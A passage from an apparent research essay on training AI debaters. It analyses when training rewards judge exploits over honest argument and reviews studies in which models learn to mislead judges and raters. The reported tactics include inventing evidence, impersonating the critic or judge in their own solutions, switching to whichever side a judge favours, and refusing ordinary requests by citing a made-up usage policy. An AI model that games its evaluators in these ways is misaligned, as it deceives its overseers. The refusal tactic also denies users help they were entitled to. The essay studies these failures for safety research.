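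A language model has no separate score for each strategy. The same weights produce all of its arguments, so an update that encourages one argument changes how likely the others are. Mei and Osband proposed a modified update that shrinks the contribution of rare, bad actions, and proved that it escapes bad starts quickly when every action has its own score. They also constructed a case with shared parameters where it can settle on a mixture of actions that isn't the best, because what helps in one situation hurts in another. That case applies to their update rather than the standard one, and in a test on handwritten digits with a shared network, their update still recovered from bad starts faster than the standard one.

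Learning that carries over from one problem to another can also help honest argument. In most runs of the puzzle experiment by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, the model learned to switch tools for all nine rules or for none. In one run, it learned to switch tools for a rule even though it had never tried the alternative tool on that rule during reinforcement learning. If careful argument is a general skill, a model could learn it from successes on easy questions and use it on hard ones. But exploits spread in the same way. Deng and colleagues found that rewarding a cheat on one problem made cheating more likely on others, and Kenton and colleagues suspect that skill at convincing a judge carries over to new problems more easily than skill at mathematics.

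The third feature is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which trainers often add to keep the model's language sensible. With a penalty of strength *β*, the best available policy uses each strategy in proportion to its starting share multiplied by *e* raised to the power *r*ᵢ/*β*, instead of using the winning strategy all the time. In the example, with *β* at 0.1, this policy uses the exploit 58% of the time, ordinary argument 26% and careful argument 16%. More training would not change those figures, because they are the optimum of the penalised objective. Careful argument overtakes the exploit only if *β* is below about 0.043, where its higher win rate outweighs the exploit's tenfold larger starting share. So the penalty can preserve a bad habit as easily as a good one. A bonus for variety instead favours an even spread over all strategies, whatever the starting habits.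 Mei and colleagues proved that such a bonus speeds up convergence, although it also keeps the final policy from committing fully to the best strategy.

### No slope toward partial honesty

So far, we have treated careful honest argument as a single strategy that the proposer either uses or doesn't. In practice, a debater would probably have to become honest gradually, and the judge's rules may not reward the intermediate steps.

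When researchers at OpenAI tested debate rules on people in 2019, they told judges to assume that at least one debater never lied or misled. This assumption is harmless in theory, because if a fully honest debater beats every dishonest one more than half the time, optimal play is honest no matter how the judge chooses between two liars. But early in training both debaters may be somewhat dishonest, so how the judge chooses between them determines most of the reward.

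Suppose a debater makes five claims in each debate and gains an advantage only if all five are honest. If each claim is honest 30% of the time, all five are honest in 0.2% of debates. Raising the rate to 40% lifts that to only 1%, a gain too small to affect training much. Raising it from 80% to 90% lifts the figure from 33% to 59%. A debater that mostly lies therefore has almost no incentive to become more honest, though the incentive is strong for one that is already mostly honest. Training can reward a more confident tone from the start if each increase in confidence wins a few more debates.

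There might still be a gradient for training to follow when both debaters lie, because the one who lies more blatantly is likely to get caught first. This depends on judges punishing any falsehood they catch, including one about a side issue. A debater caught lying will argue that the point didn't matter, and a reasonable judge will sometimes agree.

### Bluffing when behind

Irving and colleagues' observation that losing debaters gain from taking risks also bears on what training finds first. An example with invented numbers shows how large the gain can be. Each debater's result is a score that follows a bell curve, and a score above zero wins the judge over. A debater who is behind and argues honestly has an expected score of −1 with a standard deviation of 1, and wins 16% of the time. Bluffing lowers the expected score to −1.5, because bluffs often backfire, but it raises the standard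 deviation to 3, so the debater wins 31% of the time. For a debater who is ahead by the same amount, the same bluff would cut the chance of winning from 84% to 57%.

A model early in training that cannot yet argue well for the correct answer will often be losing, so it gets practice in bluffing before it has learned the arguments that would make bluffing unnecessary. Irving and colleagues note that taking risks can also be useful, because a losing debater may look for a subtle argument that turns out to be right. Whether a model learns to bluff or to look for such arguments depends again on which it already does and how often that wins.

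Graded scores would remove the incentive to bluff in this example. If the debater were rewarded with the judge's leaning, bluffing would lower its reward by half a point whether it was ahead or behind. But the judge would have to give a meaningful number rather than a verdict, and a debater that can sway verdicts may be able to sway the number too.

*Debate Minus Factored Cognition* describes a more persistent form of the problem. If even honest arguments have convincing false replies, a debater that has run out of honest replies can keep going with false ones. Whoever speaks last then wins, so the side that would otherwise lose has perhaps a 50% chance of winning. Demski pointed out that a debater loses nothing by replying dishonestly only when it would otherwise have to concede, so training gives it no incentive to stop. If Shah is right that some honest arguments have no convincing false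 reply, the tactic eventually fails against an expert, but a beginner's opponent may not have found those arguments yet.

### Training to persuade

Irving and colleagues raise a broader objection to their own proposal, that training a model to be as convincing as possible sounds a lot like training it to deceive. They reply that the obvious fixes seem to make the problem worse. For example, if a trainer tried to reward both debaters when both are honest, the two could cooperate on a pair of lies that sound consistent, because nobody has an independent test for honesty. The lack of such a test is why the trainer wanted a debate in the first place. Keeping the game adversarial at least gives each debater a reason to expose the other. Irving and colleagues add that ordinary reinforcement learning can also teach a system to fool whatever measures its performance.

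The reply is a fair defence of debate against the alternatives, and it explains the choice to keep the game zero-sum. But it doesn't address whether training finds judge exploits before honest argument. An incentive to expose lies helps only once a debater can expose them convincingly, and until then both debaters earn reward for persuasion of any kind.

Kenton and colleagues saw something like this when they asked a critic to persuade the judge of the true verdict, whether the proposer's solution was right or wrong. When the solution was flawed, getting the judge to recognise and adopt the true one appeared considerably harder to learn than pointing out mistakes or exploiting the judge's blind spots.

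### What an opponent changes

The main objection to the three-strategy model is that it leaves out the other debater. It holds the exploit's win rate at 80% throughout, which would be reasonable for an AI that argues alone before a frozen judge. But in self-play, the critic would get constant practice against an exploit that common.

Suppose the critic learns to answer the exploit, and the exploit's win rate falls to 40%. The proposer's average drops to about 0.41, so the exploit is now slightly worse than average and its score starts to fall. The push on careful argument rises to 0.0049, nearly five times what it was. Ordinary argument, which wins 50% of the time, now does better than the exploit too. That may matter more, because a proposer that has gone back to incomplete honest arguments might only need to add the missing facts. But careful argument is still just as rare. Training can't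 reinforce it until the proposer produces it, and 92% of batches of eight don't contain it.

The reply also assumes that the critic finds a good answer to the exploit, and the critic learns through the same kind of update. Early in training, it may often make vague accusations that the proposer has left something out and rarely produce a sound refutation. The judge also has to respond to the refutation. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which did not train the debaters, found that adding a critic improved a judge's decisions only when two conditions held together. The critic had to be better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge had to treat the critic's position as a claim to check rather than testimony to summarise. If either condition fails, there is little reason to expect the exploit's win rate to drop. If both hold,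 the win rates in the formula change as the debaters learn, and the outcome depends partly on whether the critic learns to refute the exploit before careful argument becomes too rare to recover.

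## Whether true positions already win before any training

The first updates push a debater toward honesty or lying depending on its starting win rates, *H* for honest arguments and *L* for lies. Researchers can estimate both rates without training by having existing models debate and counting how often each side wins.

When one copy of a model is assigned the correct answer and another copy a wrong one, judge accuracy is the share of debates that the correct side wins. If the judge is right 76% of the time, a debater wins 76% of its debates with the correct answer and 24% with the wrong one, a gap of 52 percentage points. The gap is twice the judge's percentage accuracy minus 100. At 50% accuracy, training favours neither answer, and below that it favours the wrong one. The gap is only a rough estimate of *H* − *L*, because a debater can argue dishonestly for a correct answer and an opponent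 with a free choice might pick the correct answer too.

### Stories the judge cannot read

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) had two copies of GPT-4-Turbo argue for opposing answers to questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words, which the judges could not read. Each debater wrote 16 versions of every speech, and a model that had not seen the story picked the one it rated most persuasive. Without a debate, model judges chose the correct answer 48% of the time and people 60%. With a debate, model judges reached 76% and people 88%.

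The researchers also tried consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge doesn't know whether that answer is correct. Model judges chose the correct answer 54% of the time, and human judges 78%. Correct consultants therefore convinced model judges only 8 percentage points more often than incorrect ones did, compared with 52 points for debaters. With human judges, the gap was 56 points for consultants and 76 for debaters.

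Khan and colleagues then tested what happens as debaters get more persuasive, using a tournament among 20 debaters built from four models with different amounts of selection and revision. The more persuasive a debater was overall, the more it gained from having the correct answer, and the more accurate the judge became. But when selection made consultants more persuasive, the incorrect ones improved more and accuracy fell. The researchers suggest that earlier training on human feedback had left the models good at defending correct answers and poor at defending wrong ones, so selection had more room to improve arguments for wrong answers. The same should be true of debaters, so the opponent's replies presumably outweighed this effect.

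Much of this may depend on a rule about quotations. Debaters could quote the story, software marked every quotation that matched the text, and judges had instructions to trust only the marked ones. A debater can't fake a marked quotation but can still mislead by what it leaves out, as with the pixels in the 2018 digit experiment. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without such a rule, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a story in which its answer was right. But when human judges got a debate wrong, the most common reason was that the correct debater had argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations, so better debaters might have widened the gap.

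Kenton and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, with judges that were weaker than the debaters. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the researchers picked the consultant's side at random. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes the effects as weak or null when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, and suggests that some of the gain in the story experiments came from fetching evidence rather than from better checking. The weaker results matter because the hardest uses of debate involve questions the judge can read in full but still can't answer.

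### Sincere argument and the judge's side

A debater can also believe a wrong answer, or argue for a correct one that it doesn't believe. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) studied belief separately from truth by using moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion, which have no answer key. Four models gave their views on 300 questions, several times each, and the study kept the 145 on which every model's view stayed the same when the question was reworded. The models then debated each other on both sides of these questions, with a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge. All four were more persuasive, as measured by a chess-style rating based on wins, when they defended the view they had already expressed.

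Two other results look less favourable to honesty. The researchers had GPT-5 compare pairs of arguments that the same model had written for opposite sides, without telling it which side the model believed. It rated the insincere arguments as clearer, more relevant and better supported. The researchers also let debaters choose a side after describing a judge whose character clashed with the debater's view. For example, a model that had put duty before retribution might hear that its judge was vindictive and inclined to vigilante justice. All four models switched sides much more often than when they had no description of the judge. (The description was only for the debaters. The real judge had no assigned character and had instructions to be objective.)

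These results are compatible because they measure different things. A verdict depends on the position as well as the writing, so a well-argued case can lose if the judge dislikes its conclusion. Carro and colleagues suggest that insincere arguments may be rated higher because lying takes effort and produces more elaborate stories, as it does in people, though they doubt how far this comparison holds. A simpler explanation is that a debater defending the less natural side has to present more evidence and attack more, and the insincere arguments did both.

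In this setting, rewarding verdicts would at first reinforce sincere argument, while rewarding the quality of individual speeches would reinforce insincere argument. In the formula *p*(1 − *p*)(*H* − *L*), an advantage for sincere argument raises *H*. A habit of choosing the judge's side instead lowers *p*, the starting share of honest arguments, whenever the judge is mistaken.

The advantage for sincere argument may partly reflect the judge's own opinions. Across 24 judgments of each question, with different debaters, Haiku picked the same side 84.5% of the time on average. The debaters also seem to have often agreed with each other, for example by consistently putting obeying the law ahead of keeping a promise. If Haiku shared those views, the sincere side was often the side it already preferred, and splitting each model's wins by sincerity can't show whether sincerity or Haiku's preference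 explains them. The second speaker also had an advantage when debaters took turns instead of writing simultaneously, winning significantly more than half the debates in all but one match-up.

### Judges who start out wrong

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) examined the judge's beliefs in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about developments in science and technology that most people know little about. Before each debate, they asked the judge about the general topic, such as whether anyone has built a reliable supersonic aircraft, and arranged the groups so that about half the judges began with a false belief. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for three rounds. In a debate about American policy in the 1970s, the debater with the true statement cited Concorde and the ban on supersonic flights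 over the United States. Its opponent replied that a government can't ban something that doesn't work yet.

Among the 92 people who judged these debates alone and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. About 21% of them switched from the false statement to the true one, and 4% switched the other way. With a lone consultant instead of a debate, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

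Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of model judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be chance, and Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Debate helped people most, as measured by the change in accuracy. But the direction of the first training steps depends on accuracy after the debate. People's verdicts put the true side 15 points ahead. Sonnet 4's put it 58 points ahead, even though the debate seems to have made that judge less accurate, and GPT-5.2's put it 81 points ahead. Of these judges, only Gemma would have given training no useful direction.

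Model judges look like better trainers than people mainly because they already knew the facts. To see how a mistaken model would judge, Carro and colleagues wrote either a true or a false general belief into each model's instructions. With a true belief, Sonnet 4 chose the true side 91.4% of the time before the debate and 93.4% after it. With a false belief, that rate fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. The false side therefore finished 84 points ahead, and training against that judge would reward falsehood from the first update. People who began with a false belief moved toward the truth, from 20.0% to 44.4%, although the false side still won slightly more than half of their verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Pro, also given a false belief, rose only from 3.5% to 20.2%.

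The study's instructions are a weak point because they asked the model both to answer from the assigned perspective and to change its mind if it heard strong reasons. Some judges may therefore have been role-playing rather than weighing the debate. Opus 4.5 is also not far ahead of some of the judges. The researchers wrote the statements without having experts check them, and only 45 of the 92 people began with a false belief.

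Still, the split shows how an average can hide what training would do on particular questions. Suppose a judge behaves like Sonnet 4 and has true beliefs on nine topics out of ten. A debater that always gives the true answer would win about 85% of the time, while one that always gives the answer the judge already believes would win 93%. If training can teach only one habit for all questions, it may well teach the true answer, since that wins far more often than the false one. If training can teach the debater what this judge believes about each topic, agreeing with the judge wins more often than always giving the true answer. In the 2025 study, models already moved toward the judge's side when given a description of the judge.

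Adding more judges helped people but did little for models. Among people, confidence-weighted votes in groups of three were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it. None of the panel methods gave model judges a significant overall gain from the debate, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three. In three-judge panels made of copies of Sonnet 4, a lone correct judge switched to the wrong answer after discussion 25.8% of the time, while a lone wrong judge switched to the correct one 17.7% of the time. In panels that mixed different models, the lone correct judge switched 18.7% of the time and the lone wrong judge 25.8%. This reversal could be due to chance in panels of three, but it was clearer in panels of seven. These results give trainers some reason to mix model judges, and little reason to expect more copies of the same model to help.

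### What a critic adds

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* gives a more direct measure of *H* and *L*. A stronger model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles, and a weaker model from the same family judged the solutions. Here *H* is the share of correct solutions the judge accepts, and *L* is the share of wrong solutions it accepts. The table shows how many percentage points each rate changed when the judge also saw a critic's opening statement. The last column shows, first without the critic and then with it, the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the problem itself.

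| Solver and judge | Task | Change in *H* | Change in *L* | Change in *H* − *L* | Judge does its own checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +1.8 | −35.0 | +36.8 | 94% → 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +12.3 | −20.5 | +32.8 | 78% → 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +33.3 | +8.5 | +24.8 | 98% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +0.9 | +4.5 | −3.6 | 67% → 16% |
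| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | +3.4 | −0.6 | +4.0 | 61% → 25% |

The critic made a large difference when the judge was Qwen3.5-35B, Gemini 3 Flash or Opus 4.5. Qwen and Gemini had been accepting too many wrong solutions, and the critic gave them concrete reasons to reject these, such as an input on which the program fails. Opus 4.5 had been rejecting correct solutions, and the critic mostly corrected this. When the judge was gpt-oss-20B or Qwen3-4B, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge mostly summarised the critic instead of checking the solution itself. Both problems occurred with both judges, so these five pairings can't show which one matters more.

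The size of the benefit also depends on the judge and its instructions. On the code problems, debate beat consultancy by 14 points with Qwen3.5-35B as judge, on a score that gives equal weight to correct and wrong solutions. A simpler judging prompt cut that to 7 points. The benefit fell to 3 points when the judge was the larger model that had written the solutions, because it needed less help. Adding a second consultant did not produce the same gain as debate, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the benefit. Later rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

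Unlike a critic in zero-sum debate, this critic was free to agree with the solution and could be judged right for agreeing. Where the critic helped, the judge's score came within 3 points of the critic's own, so a judge could have done about as well by copying the critic's opinion. A zero-sum critic disagrees with everything, so its opinion carries no information and the judge can learn only from the content of its objections. These results may therefore overstate the starting advantage in a game that doesn't reward the critic for agreeing.

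### Selection as a cheap imitation of training

In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, an AI safety research group, ran a debate experiment in which the critic had to attack the proposer's solution. The experiment imitates training without changing any weights. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. In the longest version of the debate, it also wrote 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged the debates by giving a probability that the solution was correct. The researchers then calculated how often the proposer would be right if it drew several solutions at random and submitted the one the judge rated most likely to be correct. Drawing more solutions, up to 20, stands in for more training. The critic can also select, by choosing the critique that leaves the judge least convinced of the solution.

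On ten competitive programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark, selecting solutions against the judge alone raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. This judge hacking required no training. Adding a critic lowered win rates, and accuracy then rose as the proposer selected more strongly. Letting the proposer answer the critic raised accuracy further.

Results on the other tasks were mixed. On visual puzzles, selection against the judge alone already improved accuracy by about 20 points, so a weak judge isn't always easy to exploit. On formal proofs, the critic helped, but letting the proposer reply lowered accuracy, and letting the proposer reason for longer worked better than debate. The full procedure cost about $500 per question, so the main experiment covered only 28 questions, each of which Sonnet 4.6 solved between 5% and 60% of the time.

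The proposer was not measurably more accurate when the critic selected its best critique than when it gave an ordinary one. The argument that self-play widens the range of starting points from which training leads to honesty needs the critic to get better at exposing lies, but here the benefit came from having a critic at all. Arcadia Alignment treats the result as tentative because harder selection made the estimates noisier and the questions may have been too easy for a better critic to matter. The proposer also may not have selected hard enough to start fooling the ordinary critic.

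A stronger critique did matter on some individual questions, and on one of them selection rewarded a critique that reached the right verdict through a wrong calculation. The question was how many steps a random walk takes on average to visit every point of a branching network. The proposer had guessed a formula that fitted the single worked example. In the smallest case with two branches, the walk starts in the middle of a line of three points. It takes one step to reach an end and four more on average to reach the other, so the answer is five, but the formula gives six. A weak critique miscalculated the answer as six, matching the formula, and left the judge 59% confident in the solution. The strongest critique miscalculated it as four, rejected the formula, and brought the judge's confidence down to zero.

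The strong critique was right about the solution, but its arithmetic was as wrong as the weak critique's. The judge noticed neither mistake. Selection favoured the critique that changed the verdict, and a miscalculation stated just as confidently could lead the judge to reject a correct solution.

Arcadia Alignment also warns that its method can't detect exploits that work across all questions, because it selects separately on each question among samples from a model that never changes. Suppose one solution in a thousand contains wording that persuades this judge whatever the problem. A draw of 20 solutions would include it only 2% of the time. Training would reinforce it on every question at once, and after its frequency doubled ten times, it would appear in nearly every solution. The group does expect the trend in accuracy to carry over to training. It cites earlier work in which accuracy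 and win rate followed similar curves under selection and reinforcement learning, with reinforcement learning going further along them. If so, the trend in accuracy is more informative than its level. But the earlier work did not involve two players, and the group is unsure how well the comparison holds when there is an opponent.

### Why a head start may not last

In several of these settings, true positions already win more often before training, so the first updates wouldn't push a debater toward lying if it could choose which position to argue. But these win rates are averages over the arguments that models write now, and training reinforces the lies that win, even if most lies lose.

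Suppose a proposer argues honestly half the time and wins 70% of those debates. Its lies win 50% on average, but 95% of them are ordinary lies that win 48%, and 5% are a strong lie that wins 88%. A study of starting win rates would find a 20-point lead for honesty. By the softmax formula used earlier, *p*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ − *r̄*), the initial gradient is +0.050 for honest argument, +0.007 for the strong lie, and −0.057 for ordinary lies, so training at first moves toward honesty and away from ordinary lies.

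If honest argument has reached 98% and each kind of lie is down to 1%, the average win rate is almost exactly 70%. Honest argument now does about as well as the average, so its push has shrunk to 0.0004. The push on the strong lie is 0.0018, so that lie is gaining on honest argument, though very slowly. The plateau protects honesty here, as the same kind of plateau protected an exploit in the previous section. A short training run would therefore end with an honest debater, but a long one would end with a liar unless the critic first learned to answer the strong lie. The critic would get little practice, because it would meet that lie in only one debate in a hundred.

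None of these studies could have found a lie like that if it were rare. Khan and colleagues chose from 16 versions of each speech and Arcadia Alignment from at most 20 solutions, so a lie that turns up once in several hundred attempts would hardly have affected their figures. Experiments that update the weights give rare arguments far more chances to win and become more common.

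## What training does to the debater that gives the answer

Comparison with a proposer trained without a critic shows what the critic contributes. Without a critic, a judge reads the proposer's answer with no objections to it, and the proposer is rewarded for the judge's approval.

### Training with no opponent

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on grade-school mathematics, using the model's own verdicts as the reward. The model wrote four answers to each question and judged them without seeing the correct one. Training then encouraged answers like those it had accepted and discouraged answers like those it had rejected. Zhou calls this self-play, but no opponent argued against the answers. After two rounds, the share of answers the judge accepted had risen from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

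Accuracy was so low because Zhou made the model answer without reasoning first. Zhou did this to leave room for a gap between the pass rate and accuracy, since that gap can't be larger than the share of wrong answers. When the model could reason, it started at 84% correct, and the gap after training was only 9 points.

The starting win rates would not have predicted this result. Before training, the judge accepted 96% of correct answers and 65% of wrong ones, so *H* − *L*, the head start for correct answers, was 31 points. But a model that can't reason has little chance of producing more correct answers, however well they are rewarded. It could still make its wrong answers more acceptable, and after training the judge accepted 91% of them, which cut the head start to 6 points. Wrong answers were also so common before training that they made up almost three quarters of the answers the judge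 accepted, so most of the answers that training could reinforce were wrong.

The problem came from the reward, not the training algorithm. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the gap barely changed and accuracy rose by 3 points. The wrong answers that passed were shorter on average than before, so extra length doesn't explain why they passed. They were neatly laid out, with mistakes in the arithmetic.

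Other judges accepted the wrong answers too. Gemma 3 12B, from a different developer, accepted 76% of the model's wrong answers before the model's training and 92% afterwards. A panel of three judges from different model families, all of which had to agree, still accepted 55%. Zhou then used such a panel as the training reward, and a fourth judge not used in training went from accepting 56% of wrong answers to 85%.

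Changing the judge's procedure largely removed the effect. The judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers when Zhou told it to recompute the answer before ruling, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing the two, even though it could see the proposed answer throughout. Zhou also used a stricter version as the training reward, in which the judge solved the problem without seeing the proposed answer and accepted only a match. That judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This stopped the hacking, but the proposer's accuracy in mathematics hardly changed.

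This remedy requires a judge that can solve the problem. Zhou's judge could because it was allowed to reason, and it got 93% of the questions right. On programming problems, a smaller judge that mostly wrote wrong solutions did slightly worse when it committed to its own solution first. Debate is meant for questions the judge can't answer alone, and committing first would help least on those.

Chance also affected the outcome. Zhou ran the experiment five times with Gemma 3 12B as both proposer and judge, changing only the random seed. Three runs ended in judge hacking and two didn't. The same starting model can evidently end up hacking the judge or not, so a basin of attraction is better thought of here as a probability than as a region with sharp edges.

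Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had earlier found a similar pattern with human raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They trained 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. The training reward came from stand-ins for people, such as a model that predicts human ratings. People then had three minutes to check each reading answer and ten to check each program. Their approval rose by 6 to 14 points after training, depending on the set-up, but correctness barely changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose from 41% to 65% in one reading set-up and from 30% to 48% for programs.

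Training mostly refined the model's existing tendency to invent evidence for wrong answers. Before training, the invented evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and the model might switch from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, it invented plausible statistics and argued consistently. This fits the argument that training reinforces what a model already produces often. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness, the model became more accurate, and its remaining mistakes misled raters far less often.

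Training against a more careful judge can teach a model to lie more elaborately. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models on general user requests that have no answer key, and used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality. When small judges scored responses without reasoning, the models learned to exploit them, and the judges' scores kept rising while the large model's scores fell. When the small judges reasoned first, the large model also rated the resulting models highly. One of these, trained from Llama 3.1 8B, had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that forbade it, and then declare its own refusal appropriate. It beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on a public creative writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1. The researchers had already added a rule to the judging instructions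 to discourage responses that merely aim for a high score.

That result weakens one argument for expecting honesty, that an elaborate lie is useful for only one question. The invented policy changes with each request, but the method of inventing it stays the same, so every training batch can reinforce that method.

### Adding a critic

In their Google DeepMind study, Kenton and colleagues compared training with and without a critic. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both proposer and critic, and the frozen judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary-school students. The judge could solve about 66% of them on its own. The proposer began slightly below that level and soon passed it. Both debaters could reason in private, and the judge saw only what they chose to show.

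The researchers used the true answers only to measure results, except in one comparison run that rewarded correct answers directly. They trained the proposer alone three times, with different random seeds, and with a critic four times, with somewhat different instructions and limits on the critic's length. Kenton and colleagues explain in a summary of the work that they intend to keep only the proposer's first answer once the model is in use. The critic is there to make the training signal more accurate, and they would accept some lying from it if the proposer's answers were correct.

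To track the judge, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares its verdicts with the truth. Let *TP* be the number of correct answers that the judge accepts, *FN* the number of correct answers it rejects, *FP* the number of wrong answers it accepts, and *TN* the number of wrong answers it rejects. Then

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)].

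A judge that is always right scores 1, one whose verdicts have no relation to the truth scores 0, and one that is always wrong scores −1.

A made-up example shows why Kenton and colleagues preferred the correlation to judge accuracy. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 65 of those and 10 of the 25 wrong ones. The judge is right 80% of the time, and the correlation between acceptance and correctness is 0.47. The proposer then learns to sound more certain, and the judge accepts 73 of the correct answers and 22 of the wrong ones. Judge accuracy drops only to 76%, because most answers are correct and a judge who accepts nearly everything is still usually right. The correlation drops to 0.19. The proposer's win rate rises from 75% to 95%, although it gives no more correct answers than before. Kenton and colleagues treat a falling correlation as their sign of reward hacking.

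When the proposer trained alone, its reward kept rising, the judge's correlation with the truth fell steadily, and accuracy peaked early and then declined. When it trained with a critic, its reward rose less and the correlation persisted for much longer. Accuracy reached a higher peak and stayed close to it.

This counts against the strongest version of the claim that training finds exploits first. Even without a critic to expose its mistakes, the proposer's accuracy in mathematics rose about six points or more above its starting level before it fell. Zhou's model never improved, but it had no means of doing so. A proposer that can learn to solve the problems seems to do some of that learning early, while solving them is still a good way to win, but it doesn't keep those gains without a critic.

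### Where the 45% comes from

Peak accuracy on problems held back from training was 72.6% for the proposer alone, 74.7% with a critic, and 77.3% when the reward came from true answers. Kenton and colleagues take the last figure as a rough ceiling and report how much of the distance to it debate recovered:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%.

Both differences are small, so the ratio is sensitive to error. The lower end of the 95% interval for debate's peak is 73.7%. If that were the true value and the other two peaks were unchanged, debate would have recovered only 23%. The ceiling also comes from a single run. The researchers estimate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is really the higher one, but they note that this estimate is overconfident because it counts several attempts at the same problem as independent evidence.

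Whether the gain lasts matters more than how large it is. A trainer can find the peak only by checking accuracy against an answer key, and a trainer with an answer key wouldn't need a judge. Without an answer key, the trainer will probably stop too late, after a proposer trained alone has lost some of its gain.

However, the critic may not be the only cause of that persistence. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate used in the runs without a critic, to keep two-player training stable, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. A proposer that changes more slowly will also take longer to discover exploits. Training a proposer alone at the lower rate would separate the two explanations. There is some reason to think slower training isn't the only cause, since accuracy in the debate runs had levelled off by about 40% of the way through, and the critic quickly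 learned to exploit the judge in early trials that didn't limit the length of its output.

### What the proposer learned to write

The proposer's solutions show how differently the two kinds of training went. In one problem, a boss adds nine numbered letters, in order, to the top of a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary types whichever letter is on top. Letter 8 has been typed by lunchtime, and the question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon.

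A proposer trained alone assumed that letter 9 arrives after lunch and that the secretary types it first. Any subset of the first seven letters may remain, so the proposer answered 2⁷, or 128. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after the secretary has typed some of the remaining letters. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, there are *k* + 2 possibilities rather than one, and the total is 704.

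The solution then included a passage written as if by the critic, ending "Bob can't find flaws", although this run had no critic. It also included several assurances that the judge would find the argument easy to follow. The judge repeated the steps, called them sound and accepted the answer.

By 30% of the way through training, the proposer impersonated the judge or the critic in this way in about 90% of its solutions, and by 60% it did so in nearly all. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 over the run. Kenton and colleagues did not see these tactics when the debate included a real critic, although the proposer still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

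A plausible reason is that a claim that the critic found nothing wrong is hard to sustain when the judge reads a list of objections right after it. In the three-strategy model, the critic would have lowered the exploit's win rate before the exploit could crowd out mathematics. Kenton and colleagues do not claim to know the mechanism, and they can't explain why accuracy under debate stays below the ceiling.

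Their measure also doesn't fully capture honesty, because it scores only the final answer. A proposer that reaches the right number through bad reasoning counts as correct, and the judge is told to rule on the same basis. This also makes the judge's task harder, because a judge that finds a mistake in the argument must still work out whether the final number is wrong. In the original theory of debate, one exposed flaw decides the outcome.

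Competition mathematics is also unusually easy to check. On questions of policy or research judgement, the judge has no calculation to check when an argument only sounds right. The judge and the debaters are also models with similar designs and training data. Kenton and colleagues accept that a person overseeing a superhuman system might face different failures, though they think developers may well use one generation of models to judge the next.

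### A judge that can't work the problem out

A judge that can solve two thirds of the problems may be doing much of its own checking. To make the judge rely more on the debate, Kenton and colleagues turned off its private reasoning and limited its visible response to under fifty words.

The weakened judge's correlation with the truth fell fastest when the proposer trained alone, more slowly with a critic, and most slowly when the proposer could also reply to the critic. Proposer accuracy was lowest when the proposer trained alone, higher with a critic, and highest with the reply, where it came close to the accuracy reached with the ordinary judge and a critic alone. Adding the reply had not helped with the ordinary judge, presumably because its verdicts were already staying reliable.

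In the runs with a reply, the judge's correlation started lower but declined at about the same rate as the ordinary judge's had with a critic alone. The researchers infer that how fast a judge gets worse may matter more than how good it is at the start, although a poorer judge also slows learning. This would be encouraging for debate, whose judges will often be poor, but the inference rests on comparing a few curves.

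A reply also helped on the coding problems in Arcadia Alignment's selection experiment. The judge there had no room to reason either, because it gave a one-word verdict.

The proposer's replies fell short of honest argument, as it began to use bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic. Training was therefore improving the network's first answers while making its defence of them worse. Developers would discard the replies before anyone used the model, but the same weights produce both the answers and the replies, and nobody has tested whether the model also argues this way outside debates.

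### Telling the proposer to be wrong

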